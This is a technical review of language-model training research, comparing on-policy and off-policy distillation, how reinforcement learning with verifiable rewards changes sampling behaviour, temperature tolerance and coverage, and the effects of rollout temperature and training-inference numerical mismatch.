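In tasks with several turns, such as solving a problem with the help of a program, on-policy training has to run the tools again for every rollout. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by reusing recorded runs of the teacher. The student reads the teacher's history up to a chosen turn, writes that turn itself, and receives the teacher's feedback on each token. The prefix contains the student's own tokens only within that turn, because the earlier turns are always the teacher's.

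Their theory compares this with an ideal loss, measured on the student's own histories with perfect targets. At each turn, the two losses differ by at most

2B · TV(student's histories, training histories) + average error of the teacher's targets on the training histories

where B is the largest possible loss against the perfect targets. Training on the student's own histories makes the first term zero but may increase the second, and the teacher's histories have the opposite effect. The student's and teacher's histories differ more in later turns, so the method selects early turns more often. It picks turn t with a probability proportional to 0.6ᵗ, which makes the fifth turn about 13% as likely as the first.

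Liao and colleagues compared replay with full on-policy distillation over the same number of updates. On six mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter student had these average scores:

| Teacher | Full on-policy distillation | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51.1% | 52.5% |

On questions that required searching Wikipedia, the two methods scored within 0.1 percentage points, so students gained nothing measurable in these tasks from practising on their own earlier turns. Replay made no tool calls during training and ran at least four times as fast per rollout. Histories from models larger or stronger than the teacher gave worse results than the teacher's own, which supports the view that a teacher's feedback is most useful on text like its own.

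### Tuned off-policy distillation

In these experiments, off-policy training was usually the baseline, and baselines often get less tuning. In October 2026, Xie, Friedman and colleagues from Apple and Duke University tested whether the advantage of on-policy distillation survives careful tuning, in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They trained several copies of a model with reinforcement learning, each on a different skill, and then distilled all the copies into one student that started from the same original model.

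They did this with four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of skills. One set combined mathematics, following instructions and querying databases. The other combined three agent tasks: household chores in a text-based simulation, online shopping and database queries. Each distillation method got its own learning rate, chosen on separate validation problems. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

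| Method | Share of teachers' gains kept, mixed skills | Share kept, agent tasks | GPU-hours, mixed skills | GPU-hours, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.2% | 99.0% | 26 | 18 |
| Soft labels on teacher text | 97.3% | 97.6% | 52 | 26 |
| Replay of teacher histories | 96.9% | 97.8% | 161 | 356 |
| Full on-policy distillation | 97.9% | 99.3% | 383 | 416 |

Across all four models, the methods differed by at most 4.6 percentage points, and none was consistently best. On tests outside the trained skills, on-policy students lost 2.5 points on average and fine-tuned students lost 3.6.

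The on-policy runs took 15 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning for the mixed skills and 23 times as many for the agent tasks. These ratios exclude the time spent generating the teachers' text, which was 14 GPU-hours for the mixed skills and 45 for the agent tasks. Adding all of that time to a single fine-tuning run reduces the ratios to about 10 and 7.

The choice of learning rate and the decision to keep only the teachers' successful outputs made fine-tuning competitive. The learning rate alone changed its validation score by up to 11.3 points. Filtering the outputs raised the share of the gains that fine-tuning kept by 6.5 to 7 points, but helped the two methods that train on student text by at most 1.6 points.

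Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons, including the one by Liao and colleagues with the Qwen3-8B teacher. They tuned both methods and gave fine-tuning only successful teacher outputs. The table shows how far on-policy distillation was ahead, in percentage points:

| Task | Published lead | Lead after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.6 | 2.8 |
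| Household chores | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Competition mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

On household chores, most of the published lead disappeared before any tuning. Xie and colleagues' first version of fine-tuning scored 65.7%, compared with the published score of 28.8%. Their version trained on every action in an episode, while the software by default trained only on the last message.

Three of the four comparisons used the same benchmarks to choose settings and to report results, which may inflate both methods' scores. Filtering also gives the fine-tuned model information about which answers are right. In the experiment on compressed models, the on-policy side had this information instead. Neither result isolates the effect of changing the prefixes.

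Other evidence also favours off-policy methods. Wang and colleagues, who developed the idea of bridges and gardens, report that their mixtures of hard and soft labels outperformed on-policy baselines for seven teacher-student pairs, using about a tenth of the training compute.

The conclusion of Xie and colleagues may not hold when the teacher is much larger than the student. They distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1.7-billion-parameter students. The fine-tuned student kept 99% of the teachers' gains on the agent tasks but lost 14.8 points on other tests. The on-policy student kept 73% of the gains and lost 3.3 points.

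### When low loss on teacher text is enough

Xie and colleagues explain how off-policy training can succeed despite exposure bias. Their argument uses the chain rule for KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality, this time with the teacher's outputs in place of human text. If both models sample at temperature 1, then

|teacher's success rate − student's success rate| ≤ √(L / 2)

L can be the smaller of two sums. The first is D(teacher ‖ student) summed over the tokens of the teacher's outputs, and the second is D(student ‖ teacher) summed over the tokens of the student's outputs. If either sum is small enough, the two models are guaranteed to write similar texts and succeed about equally often.

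Because L is the sum of the losses over all tokens, the loss per token has to be extremely low to guarantee similar success rates. For outputs of 2,000 tokens, an average loss of 0.00001 nats per token gives L = 0.02, and the success rates can then differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The guarantee holds even if the student never recovers after leaving the teacher's range of text. If a student leaves that range with a probability of 0.00001 per token and fails every time it does, it fails in only about 2% of 2,000-token outputs. Off-policy training can therefore match on-policy training through noise suppression alone, as long as the student imitates the teacher closely enough.

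This is most plausible in the setting Xie and colleagues studied. The teachers started from the same model as the student and had the same architecture, so the student could in principle match any one of them exactly. There is no proof that one student can match several at once, but a single model trained on all the skills with reinforcement learning did nearly as well as the separate teachers, or better.

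When the models are already close, the direction of the divergence hardly matters either. If the two models' probabilities for every token differ by a factor of at most 1.1, then D(teacher ‖ student) and D(student ‖ teacher) also differ by a factor of at most 1.1. The bound is looser when the models differ by a factor of 20 on some tokens.

Fine-tuning on only the teacher's successful outputs moves the student towards the teacher's distribution conditioned on success, in which every output succeeds. This may be why filtering out failures helped fine-tuning so much, though that distribution exists only for problems the teacher can sometimes solve.

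A compressed model, by contrast, probably cannot reproduce its teacher's predictions closely enough for L to be small. It will often depart from the teacher's text, which makes feedback on what it writes next more valuable. That would reconcile the results of Xie and colleagues with those of Chen and colleagues, but it explains the experiment with larger teachers less well. The student in that experiment was also too small to match its teachers exactly, yet fine-tuning still kept more of the teachers' gains. Xie and colleagues did not calculate L for their trained students, so the bound is only a possible explanation for why the methods tied.

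### Better scores and better recovery

These distillation experiments mainly report students' scores on whole problems. A higher score could mean that the student suppresses noise better, recovers from it better, or is better at mathematics. The drop in loops among compressed models is closer to a measure of stability, but it is also ambiguous, because the student may enter loops less often or leave them more often.

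MOTAB trains recovery most explicitly, because its training texts contain the student's own faulty steps followed by a correction. When Wang, Yan and colleagues left out the faulty steps, accuracy fell from 34.2% to 32.1% on AIME 2024 and from 85.6% to 83.6% on MATH-500. The AIME figures come from eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so a 2-point difference could easily be chance. The scores also don't measure whether the students corrected more of their mistakes.

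The students that Xie and colleagues trained would suit a direct test of recovery from planted errors, because four training methods produced nearly equal scores from the same starting model. If the on-policy students recovered more often than the others, on-policy training would have a benefit that ordinary benchmarks don't show. This benefit would matter most where models make mistakes more often than they do on those benchmarks.

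## Temperature tolerance after reinforcement learning

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model sample more bad tokens. If this lowers accuracy less after reinforcement learning than before, the training has made the model more tolerant of sampling noise. Either noise suppression or recovery could explain such a result, as in La Rosa's comparison of Llama and Hermes.

### Accuracy at different temperatures

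In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature of a base model and of a version trained with RLVR. The base model performed worse above temperature 1, where its text became more random and less coherent, while the RLVR model's performance stayed fairly stable.

Some of the base model's losses may have been failures to state an answer, like those La Rosa observed. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same prompt without worked examples, and base models often respond to such prompts with unformatted or nonsensical text. Reinforcement learning largely removes this problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes a training run in which the share of Qwen3-4B's rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%.

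Further reinforcement learning can also make a model less sensitive to very low temperatures. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with PPO on just eight mathematics problems. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0 | 70% | 81% |
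| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 84.3% | 81% |
| AIME 2024 | 0 | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.6 | 32.5% | 30% |

At temperature 0, the model solves 55 more problems on MATH-500 after the extra training, but only three more on AIME. The training may have helped by shortening the answers, which fell from an average of 4,842 tokens to 1,965 on MATH-500, since a shorter answer has fewer points at which the model can fall into a loop. It cannot have helped here by suppressing noise, because greedy decoding has no random draws. The starting model was already a reasoning model, not a base model.

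Entropy minimization makes a model more confident by lowering the entropy of its output, without checking whether its answers are right. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten updates, using one problem and no reference solution. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, about as high as in several models trained with RLVR. But the entropy-minimized model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell steadily as the evaluation temperature rose, while higher temperatures often improved the models trained with reinforcement learning.

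Noise suppression can limit the harm from a higher temperature, but it cannot explain an improvement. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves useful tokens from low ranks to middle ones, where they are selected often only at a higher temperature. As evidence, they report that the skewness of the models' scores, a measure of asymmetry, fell after reinforcement learning and rose after entropy minimization. This evidence is weak because skewness does not track the rank of any particular token. Doubling every score also leaves skewness unchanged, so it cannot be used to measure sharpening. Another possible explanation is that more randomness breaks up loops, as it did in Arora and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

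### Tolerance without recovery

Noise suppression alone can make a model tolerant of temperature. In a hypothetical example, two models each make 100 choices between a good token and a bad one, and a single bad token ruins the answer. At temperature 1, the probability of the bad token at each choice is 1% for model A and 0.01% for model B.

| Temperature | Bad token, model A | Success, model A | Bad token, model B | Success, model B |
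|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 95% | 0.00002% | 100% |
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 1% | 0.2% | 81% |

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. At temperature 1.5, Model A's odds in favour of the good token fall from 99 to 1 to about 21 to 1, and Model B's fall from 9,999 to 1 to about 464 to 1. The two models therefore perform almost equally well at 0.6 but very differently at 1.5, although neither recovers from mistakes.

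Recovery from bad tokens could produce almost the same success rates. Suppose model C draws bad tokens as often as model A but recovers from 99% of them at temperature 1 and 95% at 1.5. Its success rates would be 99% and 80%, close to model B's. Recovery plausibly declines at higher temperatures because new bad draws can interrupt a correction. Models B and C therefore cannot be distinguished by their accuracy at different temperatures, and the sweep by Yue and colleagues has the same ambiguity.

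### Comparing models at equal entropy

Raising the sharper model's temperature can partly offset a difference in sharpness. Yue and colleagues ran the base model at temperature 0.6 and raised the RLVR model's temperature until the two had about the same entropy. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, they had to raise the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9, which increased the RLVR model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47.

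Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The RLVR model's pass@k was slightly higher at the higher temperature than at 0.6, but it remained below the base model's. Lower entropy therefore explains only part of the difference in coverage, the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

The test also rules out the possibility that RLVR only widened every gap between scores by a factor of 1.5. In that case, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 would have restored the base model exactly, including its coverage.

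It compares coverage at one matched setting, so it does not measure temperature tolerance, which would require tracking how accuracy falls as noise increases. Even a test of accuracy at matched entropy would equalize only the models' average uncertainty, not how often they sample a harmful token. Suppose one model chooses evenly between "great" and "excellent" at every tenth position and is certain everywhere else. Another gives 1.3% of its probability to an error at every position. Both have an average entropy of about 0.07 nats per token. Over 100 tokens, the first model makes no errors, while the second writes an error-free text only 27% of the time.

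Each model's entropy is also averaged over its own output, so the two averages cover different prefixes. Measuring recovery from errors on its own would still require inserting the same errors into both models' outputs.

RLVR does not always lower entropy per step. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, sampled 32 answers to each question in five mathematics benchmarks. They measured the average entropy per token and the entropy of the final answers, which is low when most attempts end in the same answer. Two of the models they tested became less certain about individual tokens but more consistent in their answers:

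| | ProRL, before | ProRL, after | DAPO-32B, before | DAPO-32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Entropy of final answers | 1.30 | 0.66 | 1.61 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | 54.5% | 65.4% | 43.0% | 61.3% |

In three other models, both kinds of entropy fell. The ProRL recipe includes measures to prevent entropy collapse, such as periodically resetting the reference model, and these measures may explain part of the difference.

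Uniform sharpening cannot explain the gains of ProRL and DAPO-32B, because their token choices became more random on average. The extra randomness may fall at harmless positions, such as the choice between two synonyms. Or these models may try more varied approaches and correct more of their mistakes before they answer. The two entropy values are consistent with either explanation.

### Replacing a few tokens

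The experiments in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* test sharpening more directly, by changing how the base model Qwen3-4B-Base chooses its tokens. In the main experiment, the RLVR-trained version's top choice replaces the base model's at the roughly 4% of positions where the two differ. The table shows average accuracy per attempt on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
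| Base model, sampled at temperature 0.6 | 10.0% |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 11.7% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RLVR model's top choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| RLVR model | 19.3% |

The RLVR model's tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On the easier MATH-500 test, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain in three pairs of models.

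Removing sampling noise had a much smaller effect. With greedy decoding, the base model still solved only 14 of the 120 problems in a single run. With the opening "Alright", using the base model's top choice where the two models disagreed added 1.5 percentage points, and using the RLVR model's choice there added another 3.7. Most of the gain after the opening therefore came from choosing different tokens rather than from choosing less randomly.

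The replacements were few, but they changed the text that followed. Substituting the RLVR model's tokens increased the average answer length from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RLVR model's own average of 6,504.

Power sampling applies temperature to the probabilities of whole texts instead of single tokens, so it can change which token ranks first at a given step. The version in this study is designed to raise each text's probability to the fourth power. On MATH-500 it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the RLVR model reached 84.4%.

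Power sampling did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME. Accuracy stayed at 10.0% on the 2022–2024 problems. It rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems, but greedy decoding reached 13.3% on the same set. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Sharpening may favour repetitive text because such text often has a high probability. The sampler is only approximate, so an exact one might do better.

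These results suggest that RLVR does more than sharpen the base model's distribution. Where the two models disagree, the RLVR model's top token is one that the base model ranks lower, and changing the temperature cannot alter the base model's ranking. Power sampling can alter it, but did not reproduce the benefit.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on up to eight of its own correct answers to each training question. Accuracy on new questions rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning the same base model on answers from its RLVR-trained version raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to that version's 74.8%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages sharpening, because the base model's answers came from a single round of sampling, while RLVR samples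 again after every update.

Yue and colleagues argue that the base model can already produce the RLVR model's reasoning. For two AIME problems, the base model gave the RLVR model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own more probable answers. But perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token, so it can stay low even when a few decisive tokens are improbable. If the log-probabilities of 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are each 3 nats lower, the average falls by only 0.12 nats, but the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵². The base model could therefore assign high probability to nearly every token of an answer and still almost never generate that answer.

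The replacement experiment does not measure recovery either, because nobody planted errors and counted how many the models corrected. But some replacements do seem to trigger corrections. In one problem, the task was to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. After the base model added 51 and 67 to get 118, the RLVR model chose "Wait" as the next token. The base model then checked for overlap between the two groups, found one pair it had counted twice, and gave the correct answer, 117.

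Such cases appear to be a small share of the total. In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2% of the replacements that changed the text, while about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, so any benefit depends on using the word at the right moment. The RLVR model's tokens may help the base model avoid errors, correct them or find a better method, and the final accuracy combines all three effects.

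### Fewer solutions over many attempts

A more consistent model can be less useful when someone is able to check many attempts and keep a correct one. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not seen in training:

| Stage of training | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
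| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage can rise before it falls. On MATH-500, the same model's coverage rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps, then fell to 95.4% after 450.

Average accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions because they weight questions differently. If a model solves one question in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, its average accuracy is 26%, and it will almost certainly solve both at least once in 256 attempts at each. If training changes these rates to 95% and zero, average accuracy rises to 47.5% but coverage falls to one of the two questions.

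Wu and colleagues recorded which questions each model solved in up to 16,384 attempts. One version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did. Both models solved another 2,388. RLVR made a correct answer far more likely on each attempt for many of these shared questions. On a hard graph-colouring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, though both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts.

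*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-4B's responses were less varied after RLVR. In 16 attempts at an AIME problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 distinct openings, and the RLVR model wrote 3.2. The number of distinct final answers fell less, from 9.4 to 8.0. With 256 attempts, the two models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%. Raising the RLVR model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.8 reduced its share to 59.1%.

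Sparse token replacement solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, significantly more than the RLVR model. Much of RLVR's accuracy gain therefore does not require the full loss of diversity. But the method has to run both the base model and the RLVR model at every step, and its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

The RLVR objective does not in itself require a loss of coverage. With a KL penalty of strength β and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal solution for each prompt is

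P(text) ∝ P_reference(text) · exp(r / β)

The ideal solution raises the probability of every right answer relative to every wrong one by the same factor, and the right answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Under this solution, the success rate doesn't fall on any question. If β is 0.2, a success rate of 1% becomes 60%.

In practice, training uses a limited number of rollouts, and all questions share the same weights. Kim and colleagues explain how this can hurt performance on hard questions. GRPO gets no signal about correctness from a group of attempts that are all wrong. If a model solves a question in 4 of 256 attempts, a group of eight will contain no correct answer about 88% of the time. Updates from easier questions still change the weights, and can make the rare correct answer less likely.

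Their results fit this account. Most questions that the base model solved in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts moved into the highest range after training. Of the questions it solved one to four times, 61.1% stayed in that range and 16.7% dropped to no successes. Chance may explain these drops, because a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of producing no success in another 256 attempts. The lack of improvement on hard questions is therefore stronger evidence for this account than the drops are.

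The entropy of the sampled answers fell at every level of difficulty. On hard questions, the model's answers became more alike without becoming much more accurate, so it often gave the same wrong answer, which majority voting cannot correct. Accuracy can therefore be stable across temperatures even on questions that the model reliably gets wrong.

A KL penalty did not prevent the loss of coverage in experiments by Yue and colleagues. Training with a weak penalty gave about the same accuracy per attempt as training without one, but much lower coverage over 128 attempts.

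### Ordinary text and random choices

Evidence about how well models predict ordinary text after reinforcement learning comes mainly from RLHF, not RLVR. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions predicted the text consistently worse, even for conversations similar to those used in post-training. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on the text did not eliminate the difference.

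An RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on its own output, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. The RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did on human text. A model may therefore suppress sampling noise strongly while it stays within its usual kind of text, but less strongly after an unfamiliar prefix. Li and colleagues did not test whether a bad token produces such a prefix.

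The RLHF models also repeated text across separate answers to the same prompt. On average, a quarter of the answers shared at least one passage about a sentence long. Researchers often call this concentration on a few outputs mode collapse. Scoring each output separately encourages mode collapse, because a model gets the highest average reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer.

Wu and colleagues measured how well ProRL, a model trained with RLVR, predicted reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 problems that neither ProRL nor its starting model could solve, perplexity rose from 8.76 for the starting model to 14.91 for ProRL. On olympiad problems that only ProRL could solve, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. RLVR can make another model's reasoning harder to predict, but these figures do not cover ordinary prose.

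Some tasks require randomness. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number between 0 and 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, while the base models chose the numbers much more evenly. West and Potts then adjusted the temperature to account for differences in entropy, but the bias remained.

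The models also played two games against an opponent that knew the probability of each move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Perfectly random play would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71.4 in hide and seek.

| Stage of training | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
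| Supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| DPO added | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| RLVR added (full Tulu 3 recipe) | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

The final stage, RLVR, lowered the score by about 3 to 5 points in three of the four comparisons and left it almost unchanged in the fourth. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO together lowered it by 13 to 84 points, so most of the loss of randomness in these models came before the final stage.

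## Sampling noise during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs sampling noise. With greedy decoding, all the rollouts in a GRPO group would be identical and earn the same reward, leaving no learning signal. Too much noise can also make the rewards in a group identical. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts contains both right and wrong answers 83% of the time. If a higher temperature cuts the success rate to 1%, only 8% of groups contain both, and the rest provide no learning signal.

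Developers therefore have to choose a rollout temperature, the temperature at which the model samples during training. It can differ from the temperature at which people use the finished model.

The amount of randomness also changes during training. Updates make the tokens of successful rollouts more probable, so the distribution tends to sharpen and later rollouts become more alike. Researchers call this entropy collapse when it happens so early that the model stops finding better answers. In the opposite failure, entropy explosion, the distribution keeps getting flatter. Penalizing a failed rollout moves probability from its tokens to others, some of them worse, which can make the next rollouts even noisier.

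### Rollout temperature

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an early version of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in two separate runs, one at a rollout temperature of 0.6 and the other at 1.0, with 16 rollouts per problem. They tested both resulting models on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6. The model trained at 1.0 learned faster and improved more overall, but they published the results only as curves.

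He, Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to entropy collapse. They write that at a temperature of 0.6, entropy either starts extremely low or falls to nearly zero within about 100 steps. In this experiment, however, entropy stayed around 0.2 because the training added a bonus for randomness whenever it fell below that level. The comparison therefore suggests that a low temperature can slow learning even without a full collapse. In their other experiments, larger groups and batches had little effect on entropy, while reusing the same rollouts for more updates made it collapse faster.

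*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 in the ProRL recipe, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Early in training, rewards at 1.2 started lower but rose steadily and overtook those at 0.6, where both rewards and AIME 2024 scores fell. The higher temperature also did better late in training, when a strong model might be expected to need less exploration. This paper, too, gives the results only as curves, and it warns that they may depend on the model.

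*Scaling Up RL* is inconsistent about why the higher temperature helped. It says in one passage that the temperature prevented mode collapse, and in another that it only delays entropy collapse. The recipe also included a KL penalty and a looser limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, which both helped preserve entropy. A tighter limit on how far an update can lower a token's probability increased entropy without improving learning.

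Only Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, published scores. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning at three sampling temperatures. The table shows accuracy in percent; LiveCodeBench tests programming. All the models trained with reinforcement learning were tested at a temperature of 0.6.

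| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, tested at 0.6 | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| Before RL, tested at 0.85 | 62.0 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 44.1 |
| Before RL, tested at 1.0 | 61.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 43.6 |
| After RL at 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| After RL at 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| After RL at 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

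Training at 0.85 gave the best score on every test, although its lead over 1.0 on AIME 2025 was only 0.1 points. Liu, Yang and colleagues explain the worse results at 1.0 by writing that the starting model performed "significantly better" at 0.85 than at 1.0. The table gives little support for this, because the differences are 0.4 to 0.9 points and the researchers put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7. Better evidence is that early training rewards were about 3% to 4% lower at 1.0 than at 0.85.

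They also tracked entropy, measured after applying the temperature. In the run at temperature 0.6, it began around 0.15 and never reached 0.2. In the run at 0.85 it rose from about 0.26 to 0.38, and in the run at 1.0 it fell from about 0.4 to 0.22. Their rule of thumb is to choose a temperature that keeps this entropy near 0.3.

In all three reports, 0.6 was the worst rollout temperature. The best temperature differed between reports, but two of them tested only two settings, and a value in between might have worked better.

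### Do noisier rollouts produce a more robust model?

A model that trains on noisier rollouts might get better at noise suppression, recovery or both. Recovery could improve because noisier rollouts contain more bad tokens, and some of the successful rollouts will include a correction.

In the AceReason experiment, entropy fell at temperature 1.0, which is consistent with noise suppression. But it rose at 0.85, so models do not simply compensate for added noise by sharpening their distributions. We cannot tell from either trend whether the models recovered from more of their mistakes.

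None of the three comparisons shows whether training at a higher rollout temperature makes a model more robust to sampling noise, because they tested the trained models at a single low temperature or did not vary it. Models could score higher at 0.6 simply because they found better solutions during training. A direct test would take models trained at different rollout temperatures, measure each one's accuracy at several inference temperatures, and then plant the same errors in their reasoning.

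### Training-inference mismatch

A second kind of noise in reinforcement learning comes from rounding. Most systems use one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, but they can give the same token slightly different probabilities. This is called training-inference mismatch.

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and a program may change its order when it processes more texts at once.

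Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, which comes from random draws, but leaves numerical noise, which comes from rounding differences. This is one reason models are not perfectly deterministic at temperature 0. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a greedy answer by Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampling program generated "that", while the training program's most probable token was a colon followed by a blank line.

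Such large disagreements are rare, but small ones can compound. By the chain rule, the ratio between the two programs' probabilities for a whole output is the product of the ratios for its tokens. The table assumes a difference of 0.1% at every token.

| Length in tokens | Ratio if every difference has the same direction | Typical difference if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | about 3% |
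| 10,000 | about 22,000 | about 10% |

In practice, the difference in log-probability between the sampling program and the training program varies from token to token. In a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could come close to 1, or a factor of about 2.7 in that token's probability. Sampling also biases the differences slightly. The model draws a token more often when the sampling program assigns it a higher probability than the training program does, so the tokens in a rollout have, on average, a lower log-probability under the training program.

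LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that when sampling used 8-bit numbers and training used 16-bit ones, the mismatch was worse in larger mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Using 8-bit numbers for both removed the part of the mismatch caused by the difference in precision and made training more stable.

### Correcting the ratio

The standard correction is importance weighting. Suppose the sampling program chooses between tokens A and B and picks A 50% of the time, while the training program would pick A 40% of the time. Giving each A a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and each B a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 restores the training program's average. For a whole output, the exact weight is the product of its tokens' weights.

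Li and Liu (2025) explain why this is difficult for long outputs. Exact weights introduce no bias, but their variance can grow in proportion to

(1 + χ²)ᵀ

where T is the length and χ² measures how unevenly the weights are spread at a single token. If the two programs' probabilities typically differ by 3%, χ² is about 0.001. At 1,000 tokens the expression is 2.7, and 1,000 rollouts provide about as much information as 370 unweighted ones. At 10,000 tokens it is about 22,000, and a few rollouts with enormous weights can determine the whole update.

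Weighting each token only by its own ratio avoids these huge products, but it doesn't correct for the prefix, which also came from the sampling program. According to Li and Liu, the resulting bias can grow with the square of the length, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation learning.

As a compromise, developers can cap the weights. With a cap of 2, an output with an exact weight of 22 counts for only an eleventh of what it should, which introduces some bias but prevents the output from dominating the update. Developers can also discard outputs with extreme ratios. Both methods reduce variance by giving up part of the correction, and both require developers to choose a threshold.

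### Training with and without mismatch

Early evidence that mismatch could ruin training came from failed runs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. Four runs collapsed after a period of stable learning, and the usual fixes did not help. Some of these runs used each batch for only one update, so old rollouts could not fully explain the collapses. This pointed to mismatch as a possible cause but did not prove it, and the researchers later limited their claims to the runs that supported those claims.

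*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides a more controlled test. It introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch of rollouts.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 reward of 0.534. Both runs drew their rollouts at random, so sampling noise alone cannot explain the difference. The vLLM run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was also unstable, so the problem is not limited to mixture-of-experts models.

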